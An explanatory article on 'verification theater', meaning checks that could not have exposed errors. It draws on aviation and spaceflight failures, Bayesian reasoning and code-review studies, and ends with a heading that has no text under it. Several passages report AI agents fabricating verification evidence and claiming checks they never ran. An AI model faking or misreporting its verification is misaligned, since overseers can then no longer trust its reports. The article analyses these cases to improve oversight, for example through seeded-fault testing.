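# Verification theater: when logs, tests and replications only look rigorous

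## What makes a check theater rather than verification?

Verification theater is checking by people or programs, whether done or merely recorded, that would have looked much the same if the result had been wrong. The term adapts the older term "security theater". By 2026 software developers were applying the new term to the work of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan, write code and operate other tools with little supervision. An agent can deliver its result with a log of every step, a suite of passing tests, a ticked checklist and a script that reruns the whole job. These are all auditability practices, meaning anything that people or programs do so that others can check a result later.

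In October 2026, OpenAI put 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts into one public repository. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, note that about 42% of the main results came with a formal version that a computer can check, and that human referees could not read such a release in a reasonable time. If results keep arriving at this rate, software will do most of the checking, so it matters what a passing check shows.

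A case from aviation shows how a check can look rigorous yet be unable to detect the defects it is meant to find. In January 2013, batteries failed on two Boeing 787-8 airliners nine days apart. One caught fire on the ground in Boston, and the other forced an emergency landing. Each time, a short circuit in one lithium-ion cell had spread to its neighbors. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had inspected every battery it made for debris and wrinkles in the cell windings, partly with a CT scanner, and had rejected fewer than one in a hundred. Rae and Alexander (2017) recount in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* that US investigators then discovered the scanner's resolution was set too coarse to show either defect. When the investigators took apart batteries already in service, they found numerous defects.

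All of this could have happened without anyone lying. GS Yuasa did run the scans, and a good scanner would give a low rejection rate on good batteries, but a scanner that could not detect the defects would give the same rate on almost any batteries.

### The practices, and four states of evidence

A log lists in order what a program or person did, and the full stored record is an audit trail. Provenance is narrower and lets a reader trace a number in a report back to the run, data and code that produced it. A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer, which comes from a test oracle. Rerunning an analysis means running the same code on the same data again, while replicating it means answering the same question with new data or independently written code. In a review, another person or program reads the work and accepts it or sends it back. With a checklist,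 whoever did the work confirms, item by item, that certain steps took place.

Evidence from a check can be in four states. It is *recorded* once something has written it down, *available* if a person who doubts the result can get it and understand it, and *inspected* once somebody has looked at it. It is *able to expose an error* if it would have come out differently had the result been wrong. The first three build on one another, because evidence must be recorded before it can be available and available before it can be inspected. The ability to expose an error is separate from the other three. A log that no one opens may contain clear proof of a mistake, while GS Yuasa's scans, which the company made for every battery, could not have shown the defects however long anyone looked.

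A missing log entry can also mislead, because it is evidence that something didn't happen only if the log would have recorded it. Before the space shuttle mission that preceded Columbia's last flight, NASA engineers had to judge whether insulating foam might again break off a certain part of the fuel tank. A report for the pre-flight review gave a 99 percent probability that it would not. The calculation left out several known losses and counted every flight with no recorded loss as a flight with no loss, although on many flights nobody had observed or recorded the state of that part. A later review put the chance of losing foam there at about 10 percent. On Columbia's last flight, in 2003, a large piece from that spot struck the wing, and the orbiter disintegrated on re-entry.

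### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the exact value of a pass. Write P(pass | sound) for the probability that a check passes when the result is sound, and P(pass | unsound) for the probability that it passes when the result is not. Then, after a pass:

posterior odds that the result is sound = prior odds × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

Odds are another way to express a probability. A 70% chance of being sound is odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. The prior odds express what a reasonable person believed before the check, and the posterior odds express what that person should believe after seeing it pass. The fraction at the end is the *diagnostic value* of the check, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, a pass carries no information.

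Suppose that 70 of 100 results are sound, and that a strict check and a lax check each pass 98% of the sound ones. The strict check also passes 30% of the unsound results, while the lax check passes 95% of them.

| | Strict check | Lax check |
|---|---|---|
| Sound results that pass (of 70) | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Unsound results that pass (of 30) | 9 | 28.5 |
| Diagnostic value | 3.27 | 1.03 |
| Confidence after a pass | about 88% | about 71% |
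| Confidence after a failure | about 6% | about 48% |

A pass on the strict check raises confidence from 70% to about 88%, while a pass on the lax check raises it by less than one percentage point, even though both take equally long to run and fill the same number of lines in the log. About 38 independent passes of the lax check would raise confidence as much as one pass of the strict check. Running the lax check 38 times on the same object would not, because those passes are not independent.

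The pass rate alone doesn't distinguish a lax check from a strict one. The lax check passes about 97 results in 100, but so would the strict check if 99 results in 100 were sound. That is why GS Yuasa's rejection rate didn't show which kind of check it had. The made-up prior of 70% also matters less than it seems to, because a check's diagnostic value doesn't depend on the prior. In real work nobody knows the prior, but the diagnostic value can be measured separately.

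Repeating a check until it passes lowers its value. If a team with the strict check allows itself three independent tries and reports a pass if any succeeds, an unsound result gets through about 66% of the time instead of 30%, and a pass lifts confidence only to about 78%. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico did something worse in April 2010. They tested the cement barrier in the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe, since a rise in pressure afterward would mean a leak. The pressure rose in all three attempts. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect" in the surrounding pipe, ran the test again on a different line, and took the steady low pressure there for a pass while the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The blowout that followed killed 11 people. The diagnostic value of a check therefore depends as much on who reads the outcome,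 and whether they may explain away a failure, as on the instrument.

A strict check has a lower P(pass | unsound), the probability of passing unsound work, than a lax one, but a clean run of passes is not enough to estimate it. The direct way to estimate it is to plant errors on purpose (seeded faults) and count how many get through. tianpan.co's *The verification step your agent pretended to perform* (2026) recommends doing this for agents that report on their own checking, using cases where verification should fail. Eigner and colleagues propose a similar method, the perturbation test, in which the tester changes one assumption, constant or data item and runs the check again. If the check still passes when that item should matter, it never used the item. In both methods, the planted errors resemble errors somebody thought of, so a check may catch them all and still miss other kinds.

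### Claim, artefact and verdict

The formula doesn't specify what passes. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim, the artefact and the verdict. The *claim* is what the author states in words, formulas or figures. The *artefact* is what runs, such as a statistical script, a formal theorem or a simulation. The *verdict* is the tool's output, such as "p < 0.05" or "proof accepted". A validated tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but it doesn't check whether the artefact matches the claim. If the script uses a different subset of the data from the one the paper describes, the verdict is correct but applies to different data from the claim.

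GS Yuasa's safety case for the 787's battery had this kind of gap. The company claimed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to other cells or start a fire. Its evidence was a single documented test in 2006, in which it drove a steel nail through a cell. The test used a development unit without the final design, mounted in a way that did not fully represent the aircraft, and was not run at the battery's maximum operating temperature. The result may have been accurate for that unit. Thales, which designed the battery subsystem, then used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis, Boeing relied on the Thales analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. All four organizations were satisfied, and much of their confidence came from that one test.

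The same gap can appear in a single line of mathematics. Eigner and colleagues demonstrated their checking system on the statement that the largest value of the function *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or 0.3679 to four places, so the statement is false if 0.37 is meant as an exact value and true if it is rounded. The system checked both readings and left the choice to a human, because no computation can settle what the author meant. The mismatch can be harder to spot in proofs. Mathematicians have documented formal proofs, accepted by the proof-checking program Lean, of statements that differ from the ones in the text. Eigner and colleagues' method is still a proposal, tried on two claims, and they have not measured how often it finds a mismatch, but the distinction between what was checked and what the author meant does not depend on how well the method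 works.

It also explains why a rerun and a replication support different conclusions. A successful rerun shows that this artefact gives this verdict on these data. It will catch a missing file, a number typed in by hand, or a program whose output changes between runs, but it will also reproduce any bug in the code. A replication with independently written code may catch the bug, because the second author has to go back to the claim and build a new artefact. For the same reason, Eigner and colleagues require a fresh formulation of the claim for each tool and forbid translating another tool's code, because translation would copy one misreading into all of them.

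Independence is difficult to achieve, however. Two people or two AI models who misread a sentence in the same way will agree, so their agreement doesn't show that either read it correctly. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that independently written programs are known to fail in correlated ways. They also concede that a single AI writes all the formulations in their system, so the same misreading could appear three times.

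### Where the idea comes from

The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave "security theater" its usual meaning. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) defines it as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. His example is the guard in an office lobby who checks that each visitor has a photo ID, which shows only that the visitor has one. *Security Theater*, an online collection of early uses, quotes his book *Beyond Fear* on the goal of giving people a feeling of security in addition to the reality. It also reports that by 2007 the head of the US Transportation Security Administration was applying the phrase to his own agency's policy of taking cigarette lighters from passengers.

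Schneier (2007) argues in *In Praise of Security Theater* that security theater is sometimes worthwhile. His example is a maternity ward that fitted newborns with electronic ankle tags against abduction, a risk he puts at 1 in 375,000. The tags did little for safety, but they calmed parents whose fear was out of proportion to the danger. This defense does not carry over well to verification. Schneier knew the abduction rate from national figures, so he could tell that the parents were too worried. With a new research result or new software, people are supposed to learn from the check whether to worry, so a check that reassures them regardless of the truth can be right only by luck.

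A second line of thought comes from accounting. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999), Michael Power argues that political demands for accountability drove the growth of auditing, and that what people expect of audits fits poorly with what audits can do. According to LSE, where Power is professor of accounting, one consequence he identified was that organizations adopted quantitative performance measures to become auditable. Such measures then exist for the sake of the inspection. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power still holds that keeping an audit trail disposes people to go on producing accounts for it, but he adds that auditing does not inherently subvert an organization's values and may enhance them.

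Rae and Alexander come closest to the definition of verification theater. They call a safety activity *probatively blind* if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. They observe that regulators typically assume an activity that demonstrates safety would equally have revealed danger. A probatively blind activity would not have, so in the formula P(pass | unsound) is close to P(pass | sound). They treat blindness as a property of a particular activity, done by particular people at a particular time, rather than of a technique in general. The conditions they connect with it include a shift of purpose from safety to compliance, so that managers care more about whether the analysis took place than about what it found, and a schedule that leaves no time to act on bad news.

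They studied four disasters in hindsight, chose them partly because the records were good, and did not compare them with projects that ended well. They present their account of the causes as cautious hypotheses. The study shows that a hazard can go undetected despite substantial, well-documented checking, but not how common this is.

Part of their definition is that theater leaves beliefs unchanged, but a good check often does too. Somebody who is already 99% sure of a result should be only about 99.7% sure after it passes the strict check in the invented example. The difference between theater and verification is whether the check could have failed and whether anyone would have believed the failure.

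Developers who work with AI agents describe a cruder form of the problem. Sami Serrag (2026), in *Verification Theater in AI Agent Work*, reports that an auditor agent in his own coding setup fabricated evidence three times. In one instance it described a web page it had supposedly rendered in a browser, with no console messages and exactly one network request, although every browser call in that turn had ended in an error. Pairing models from different vendors to catch each other's mistakes did not help, but a simple script did, by refusing to publish the code because the required evidence did not exist. This is one developer's account of his own system, but his remedy fits the formula. He keeps a few checks short enough to read in full, and tests each with an input that should pass and one that should fail. akoskm, in *Nothing Failed. That's the Problem*, uses "theater" for something milder,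 agent-written tests that still pass after somebody breaks the code.

### Fraud, weak checks and records with another purpose

Unlike theater, fraud requires someone who knows that a result or a check is false and presents it as true. Most of the people in Rae and Alexander's cases seem to have believed what they signed. The two can overlap, since an invented test report would also have looked the same whatever the truth. Intent is a poor guide with AI agents. According to an argument on tianpan.co, an agent whose training rewards the sentence "I verified this" will learn to write it, because that takes less work than verifying. The remedy is the same seeded fault, whether or not this is a kind of lying.

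A check can be weak without being theater. If a check passes 60% of unsound results, a pass in the invented example raises confidence from 70% to about 79%, and reporting this as a modest gain misleads nobody. A weak check becomes theater gradually, as its diagnostic value falls toward 1 while people draw the same confidence from a pass.

A check may also be good at catching one kind of error and useless for catching another. In *The Verification Problem* (2026), a developer describes a fault in a product's signup process that an agent reviewer, the developer's own reading of the code, and a full set of unit, integration and browser tests all missed. The developer found it by clicking through the product as a customer would. Those tests may well have been good at catching other faults, so it would be unfair to call them theater, but offering them as proof that customers could sign up would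 have been theater.

Finally, people keep some records for reasons other than confirming a current result. A flight recorder does not make anyone more confident that the aircraft will land, and nobody considers that a flaw. Rae and Alexander call such activities non-probative, without meaning it as a criticism. Some records deter carelessness, because people take more care when they know that someone may read the log. In the formula, this benefit raises the prior odds, since more of the results are sound, but it does not change the diagnostic value of the log. The problem arises when somebody offers the existence of the record as a reason to believe the result. Serrag built a dashboard that condensed his agents' work into summaries he could approve with a signature. He has kept it on display as a failed control, because the agents he was supposed to be overseeing wrote the summaries.

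## How many faults do human code reviewers find?

The value of a reviewer's approval, like that of any other pass, depends on how often reviewers approve faulty code. Researchers can measure this by planting faults and seeing who notices them, or by comparing the faults that reviewers caught in real projects with the ones that surfaced later. People, not AI agents, wrote the code in the studies below, so the results are a baseline for how well people read code, but they don't show whether people read an agent's code better or worse.

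### From the inspection meeting to the pull request

Formal code inspection comes from IBM in the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a team of four: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator, who is a trained programmer and preferably works on another project. A design inspection begins with an overview, which the team can skip when inspecting code. Each member then studies the material alone, using a checklist of clues to errors and a ranking of the most common error types from recent inspections.

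At the meeting, one member explains the work in his or her own words, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The others point out errors as they see them. The moderator records each error with its type and severity, and the meeting moves on, because Fagan doesn't let the team look for solutions there. The moderator reports within a day, the author fixes the errors, and the moderator confirms that every one has been dealt with. If the author had to rework more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Sessions last two hours at most, since teams find fewer errors after that.

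Fagan measured how well this worked by the share of errors already in the product that an inspection found. In 1975, two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote a program of 4,439 statements, and groups of three to five people inspected its design and code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use turned up no more, so the inspections had caught 82%. In a systems programming project, the share was about two thirds.

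These percentages probably overstate how well the method works. Fagan could count only the errors that somebody eventually found, so the total leaves out any error that no user ran into during those six months. He also warns that his operating-system figures do not represent every situation. Still, unlike most later reviews, his procedure produced an estimate of what the reviewers had missed. Fagan reasons that if a team usually finds half the errors and has just found ten, about ten are left.

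*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* reports that companies found inspections hard to adopt and easy to skip when schedules were tight. Most large, successful open-source projects adopted a lighter kind of review instead, and many companies have since done the same. Today it usually takes the form of a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that somebody reviews before it is added.

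*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) describes code review for Google's Chrome browser. A developer submits a change and invites reviewers, who either reply "lgtm", for "looks good to me", or propose improvements. The developer revises the change or answers the comments, and this repeats until the reviewers are satisfied and the developer can merge the code. Reviewers don't have to meet, prepare for a set time or cover every branch, and nobody estimates how many errors remain. The record of an "lgtm" doesn't show how long the reviewer spent reading.

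### Planted faults

Planting faults solves Fagan's problem with the total, because the experimenters know how many there are. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked developers to review a Java change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, as they would at work. The researchers did not tell them about the two faults it contained. In one file, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 were supposed to get a 10% discount, according to the comment above a function, but the code left out level 2. In another, a missing "break" statement made the program multiply the shipping cost for the UK by the UK rate and then again by the rate for countries not on its list. About half of the developers saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw them the other way round.

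Of the 106 participants, 52 found the discount fault and 50 found the shipping fault. Only 26 found both, and 30 found neither. The files were short and contained common mistakes, and 72 participants were working software developers. These rates may be a little high for everyday reviewing, because Fregnan and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than ten minutes and wrote no remarks.

Developers were more likely to find the fault in the discount file when that file came first (34 of 56, or 61%) than when it came last (18 of 50, or 36%). For the shipping fault, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most did not think the position of a file had affected them. Years of experience with Java or with reviewing did not predict who found either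 fault.

The same researchers looked at 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source Java projects. Files further down the list drew fewer comments, even after controlling for the size of the change and for test files, which tend to come late in the alphabet and get less attention anyway. The experiment makes it less likely that this happens only because people put their important files first, since the researchers chose the file order there.

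Suppose that reviewers approve whenever they notice nothing, and that they approve 98% of sound changes, as in the invented example in the previous section. By the formula given there, an approval has a diagnostic value of about 2.5 for a fault like the one in the discount file if the file came first, and 1.5 if it came last. Somebody who was 70% confident before the approval should then be about 85% confident in the first case and 78% in the second. Review by attentive people is therefore not theater, but an approval adds less confidence than "reviewed and approved" suggests. A second reviewer would probably add less than an independent check would, because the common review tools sort files alphabetically and would show both people the same file last.

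### What reviewers write about

Finding faults is only part of what reviewers do. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from 9 industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% of the defects did not affect the software's visible behavior but concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Developers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but only about one comment in eight was about a defect. Suggestions for improving the code were more common, and developers also learned about each other's work through reviewing.

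Neither result shows that reviewers are bad at finding faults, since most comments will be about something else if most changes contain no fault. But the results do mean that a long discussion under a pull request is weak evidence that anyone checked whether the code gives the right answer, because it may have been about variable names.

Review comments about security defects are rare, though such defects matter a great deal. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, collected 432,585 review comments from four projects in the OpenStack and Qt communities. They narrowed these to 20,995 with a keyword search, read those, and found 614 that pointed out a security defect, or about one in 700 of all the comments collected. Developers usually made the changes that reviewers asked for. When they did not, the main reasons were that they disagreed with the reviewer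 or thought the defect was not worth fixing at that moment. Fagan's inspection had a final step for such cases, in which the moderator had to see every error resolved before the work moved on.

### The defects that Chromium OS reviewers missed

To learn what reviewers overlook, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared code reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. They borrowed this case-control design from medicine, where researchers start from an outcome and look back for what distinguishes the people who had it from those who did not. They drew on 404,878 reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system. They searched the comments for 105 security-related words, read the matches, and found 516 reviews in which somebody had caught a real security defect. To find the misses,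 they traced 239 security defects that the project had fixed later back to the changes that introduced them, and identified 374 reviews that had let one through.

It would be wrong to conclude that reviewers catch 516 of every 890 defects, or 58%. The researchers assembled the two groups separately, and the ratio between them depends on how they searched. The comparison between kinds of defect is more informative. In this sample, reviewers had caught:

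| Kind of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Improper synchronization | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Improper validation of input | 9 | 72 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues explain the split by how much of the program a reviewer has to understand. A reviewer can spot a dangerous function on a single line and check the size of a buffer from a few lines. To tell whether the program has already released a resource, the reviewer may have to read code in several other places, and a gap in input validation often shows only when somebody runs the program with bad input. This fits an earlier experiment by Baum and colleagues, which Fregnan and colleagues summarize, in which reviewers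 with more working memory were better at finding faults spread over several places. Memory mattered much less for other faults.

The search method may partly explain one of the starkest rows, the 3 in 65 figure for using a resource after its release. Caught defects entered the sample only if the review comments contained certain words, while missed defects came from the bug tracker regardless of wording. Yu and colleagues later reused the word list and had to add a category for "use after free", the usual name for this defect. If Chromium OS reviewers caught such defects but described them in words outside the list, the true figure is higher. The general pattern covers many kinds of defect and probably does not depend on this row.

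Paul and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to see which features of a review were associated with catching the defect. The strongest was the number of directories the change touched, with each additional directory lowering the odds of a catch by about 24%. If the author had marked the change as a bug fix, the odds were 4.55 times as high, perhaps because the label made reviewers more careful. Reviewers were also more likely to catch defects in files they had often reviewed before. The number of reviewers made no detectable difference.

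Reviewers who had done more reviews of any kind were less likely to catch the defect. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue, haste and a lack of specific security skills as possible reasons but do not claim to know which is right. Another possible explanation is that the project sends its hardest changes to its most experienced reviewers. The study covers one project and can't separate these explanations, but it gives some reason to doubt that an experienced reviewer's approval is worth more.

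### Asking for the fault, with or without a checklist

Fagan gave his inspectors checklists because, in his experience, people have to be taught or prompted to find errors. His questions for code include whether the program tests the correct variable and whether each branch leads to the right place. One inspected sample had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing than a sample that had gone through a walk-through, a looser group discussion. But inspections also differed from walk-throughs in the moderator, the roles and the follow-up, so the comparison doesn't show what the checklist contributed.

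In *Less Is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues report an online experiment in which 150 participants reviewed a change that contained security vulnerabilities. Asking reviewers to focus on security raised the probability that they would find a vulnerability about eightfold. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve the result, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change and its vulnerabilities.

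Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Seeing an earlier comment about one bug reminded participants of bugs that they would not normally look for, and it did not make them overlook others. Most of the benefit seems to come from telling reviewers to look for something in particular. Reviewers who open a pull request with no question in mind will tend to notice what they usually notice. The checklist result applies to one kind of fault and one kind of list, and the lack of a significant benefit does not prove that there is none. These experiments also do not address compliance, which is a further question for checklists in medicine and publishing.

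### Does more review mean fewer defects after release?

If review catches faults, program components that reviewers examined closely should have fewer defects after release. McIntosh and colleagues tested this on the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (2014). They compared the number of defects that users and developers reported for each component after a release with measures of review, such as how many changes went in without any discussion. They estimated that low participation was associated with up to five additional defects in a component.

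Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis with McIntosh's own Qt data, then applied the method to six releases of Chrome. Leaving the review measures out of the model reduced the share of variation in defects it explained from 62% to 61% for Qt 5.0 and from 66% to 64% for Qt 5.1. Nearly all of the model's predictive power came from a component's size, its earlier defects and the number of people who had worked on it. The review measures were also unstable. The number of rushed reviews dropped out of the model for Qt 5.0 but was one of the strongest predictors for 5.1, and the length of discussion mattered in Qt but not in Chrome. When they discussed this with McIntosh, he said he did not believe review measures could dominate the traditional ones.

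Much of the trouble comes from correlated measures. A component with a bad history gets more changes, more authors and more reviews, and a regression can't reliably separate their associations with later defects. Krutauz and colleagues therefore also fitted Bayesian networks, which model direct dependencies between variables. With all the data combined, review measures had only indirect links to later defects. In Qt 5.0 alone, the chance of a defect was 5.6% in directories with no undiscussed changes and 42.3% in directories with two or more. But directories with many changes will also have more undiscussed ones, so the difference may partly reflect how often people changed the code.

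McIntosh and colleagues found an association in a few projects, and the reanalysis shows that it depends on which other variables the analyst keeps. The reanalysis does not show that review fails to catch faults. Chrome requires a review for every change, so it has no unreviewed code for comparison. If reviewers put more effort into risky components and remove some of the faults there, the components' higher risk could hide the benefit, just as a medicine can look ineffective because sicker patients often take more of it. The measures are also counts of comments, reviewers and elapsed hours, which are weak evidence of whether anyone followed the logic.

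The planted-fault experiments show that reading finds faults, but the release data suggest that the statistics a review tool collects are a poor guide to how much reading took place. The second finding matters most to somebody judging a result by its record.

### How long it takes to read 10,000 lines

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work and record their own defects. They found that developers removed a larger share of defects when they read more slowly, even after allowing for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, developers found more than half of the defects in their code. Krutauz and colleagues call a review rushed when it exceeds 200 lines an hour.

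Fagan's planning figures for systems code are 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting, and everybody on the team does both. Code inspections at Aetna went much faster, at 709 lines an hour for preparation and 539 for the meeting. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an article on a trade site, advises staying under 500 lines an hour and recommends 200 lines per review, with a maximum of 400. Its evidence is that reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger reviews. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so part of that drop might be because the code in the larger reviews was cleaner.

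Suppose an AI agent has written a 10,000-line experiment, with code to prepare the data, run the models and compute the statistics. Dividing 10,000 by each rate gives the time one person would need to read the code once.

| Rate | Lines per hour | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|
| Fagan, systems code | 125, then 150 in the meeting | 147 |
| Kemerer and Paulk | 200 | 50 |
| Fagan, Aetna program | 709, then 539 in the meeting | 33 |
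| AgileConnection, upper limit | 500 | 20 |

A team of four would need about 587 working hours at Fagan's slower rates and 131 at the faster ones, before fixing anything. The middle figure of 50 hours for a single reader is probably the most useful. At Fagan's limit of two two-hour sessions a day, that would take twelve and a half working days. Somebody who approves the same experiment after four hours has covered 2,500 lines an hour, more than twelve times the recommended rate.

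Fifty hours may also be too few, because the developers in Kemerer and Paulk's data were reading their own code and knew what each part was for. Someone reading an agent's code has to work that out. On the other hand, not every line of an experiment can change its result, so a reader can save some time by skipping code that only formats plots.

Even the full reading misses many faults. If the experiment contains five faults and the reader has an independent 50% chance of noticing each one, the chance of noticing all five is about 3%. The chance of noticing at least one is about 97%, and one serious fault may be enough to send the whole experiment back. Careful reading is therefore much better at showing that an experiment has problems than at showing that none remain.

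### Reading code when nobody knows the answer

All of these studies assume that someone can say what the code should do. Fagan defines an error as anything that causes a malfunction or keeps the program from reaching "expected or previously specified results". In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, the comment above the discount function gave the rule, so a reviewer only had to compare it with the code below. Research code often lacks such a rule, and its correct output is usually unknown because the research was done to find it.

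A script that should exclude patients under 18 might instead exclude everyone aged 18 or under. It would still run without errors and give an estimate close to the correct one. The mistake is as small as the one in the discount function, but a reviewer who has the study's protocol has a fair chance of seeing it. With only the script, the reviewer has nothing to compare it with, since excluding patients aged 18 or under is a reasonable rule.

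The pattern from Chromium OS probably carries over to research code. Reviewers should notice a good share of the mistakes that are visible within a few lines, such as a reversed sign or a number typed in by hand. To notice that a script joins two tables on the wrong column, or lets test data into a model's training data, they have to keep several files in mind at once. Chromium OS reviewers mostly missed faults of that sort, even though they were working on a mature project with written conventions and colleagues who knew the code.

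Researchers can supply part of what is missing by writing down what each step should do before anybody reads the code. Fagan's teams worked this way, with the design documents and the designer present. The person who posed the research question has to write or at least check this description. If an agent writes both the description and the code, both can contain the same misreading of the question, and comparing them line by line will not reveal it.

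## What happens to human review when AI multiplies the output?

Careful reading is slow, and AI coding tools make it easy to write more code than anyone has time to read. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the engineers a target of doubling the pull requests each of them merged per month, within a year and with the help of AI. The company paid for the tools and did not cap their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

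The developers reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, and by then the company was labeling about 90% of pull requests as created by AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

How much of the increase the tools caused is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, but two stricter methods gave smaller effects that could be due to chance. Reviewers still had to deal with the extra code, whatever its cause.

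### Where the extra pull requests went

Pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The average developer went from changing about 5,200 lines a month to 12,500. At 200 lines an hour, the reading rate from the previous section, a colleague would need about 26 hours to read the earlier month's work once and 63 hours to read the later month's.

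Reviewers didn't spend those hours. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that a reviewer approved without writing anything stayed at about half. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

These percentages don't show how the amount of reviewing changed, because the total number of pull requests grew so much. The company now handles about 310 for every 100 it used to handle. If the shares and the volume start from the same months, the amounts are roughly as follows.

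| What a pull request received | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent human approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, but there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each one commented on about as many as before. A direct count by He and colleagues agrees with this. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention, and most of the extra code was approved without comment or received no human review.

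Waiting times support this. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that got a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more of them were skipping careful human review. Human reviewers didn't get faster, and the company kept pace by sending them fewer changes.

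### Signs that quality held up

If reviewers were letting bad code through, some of it should have been undone later. He and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways and found little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

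They also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days of merging an AI-labeled change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. The difference of about half a point could easily be chance, so developers seem to have been busier in general after merging AI-written changes and not especially busy with repairs.

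Other evidence goes against the idea that reviewers were approving AI code without checking it carefully. After the target was announced, AI-labeled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after controlling for size. They took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge, and were just as likely to get a human review. If reviewers had trusted the tool and clicked "approve", there should have been fewer comments and faster merges.

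However, these comparisons are between changes made in the same month, so they can't detect a decline in scrutiny that affected all changes alike, and the shares above suggest there was one. A longer review may also include more time when the reviewer was doing something else. One measure suggests the opposite of these comparisons. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, though the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones.

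### Why the revert rate is a coarse measure

A faulty change leads to a revert only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change, and decides that undoing the change is better than patching it. Leaving aside the sound changes that people undo for other reasons:

revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × share of faulty changes that somebody reverts

Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and developers revert one in ten of those, so the revert rate is 1%. If the faulty share rises to 15% and developers revert only one in fifteen, the rate is still 1%, even though 50% more faults now reach users. This could well happen when people read less of the code, because they will find it harder to trace a fault to its source in code they have never read. The revert rate is supposed to reveal a decline in attention, but it also depends on that attention.

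At this company, the measure counts pull requests that were reverts, but it doesn't show whether an AI or a person wrote the changes they undid. The check on follow-up repairs covers only fixes the original author makes within two weeks, so it misses a fault that a colleague repairs a month later. He and his colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability, and they claim only that they have evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

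The measure would be weaker still for research code, because a script that gives a slightly wrong estimate draws no customer complaints, so nobody has a reason to revert it.

### Open-source AI projects on GitHub

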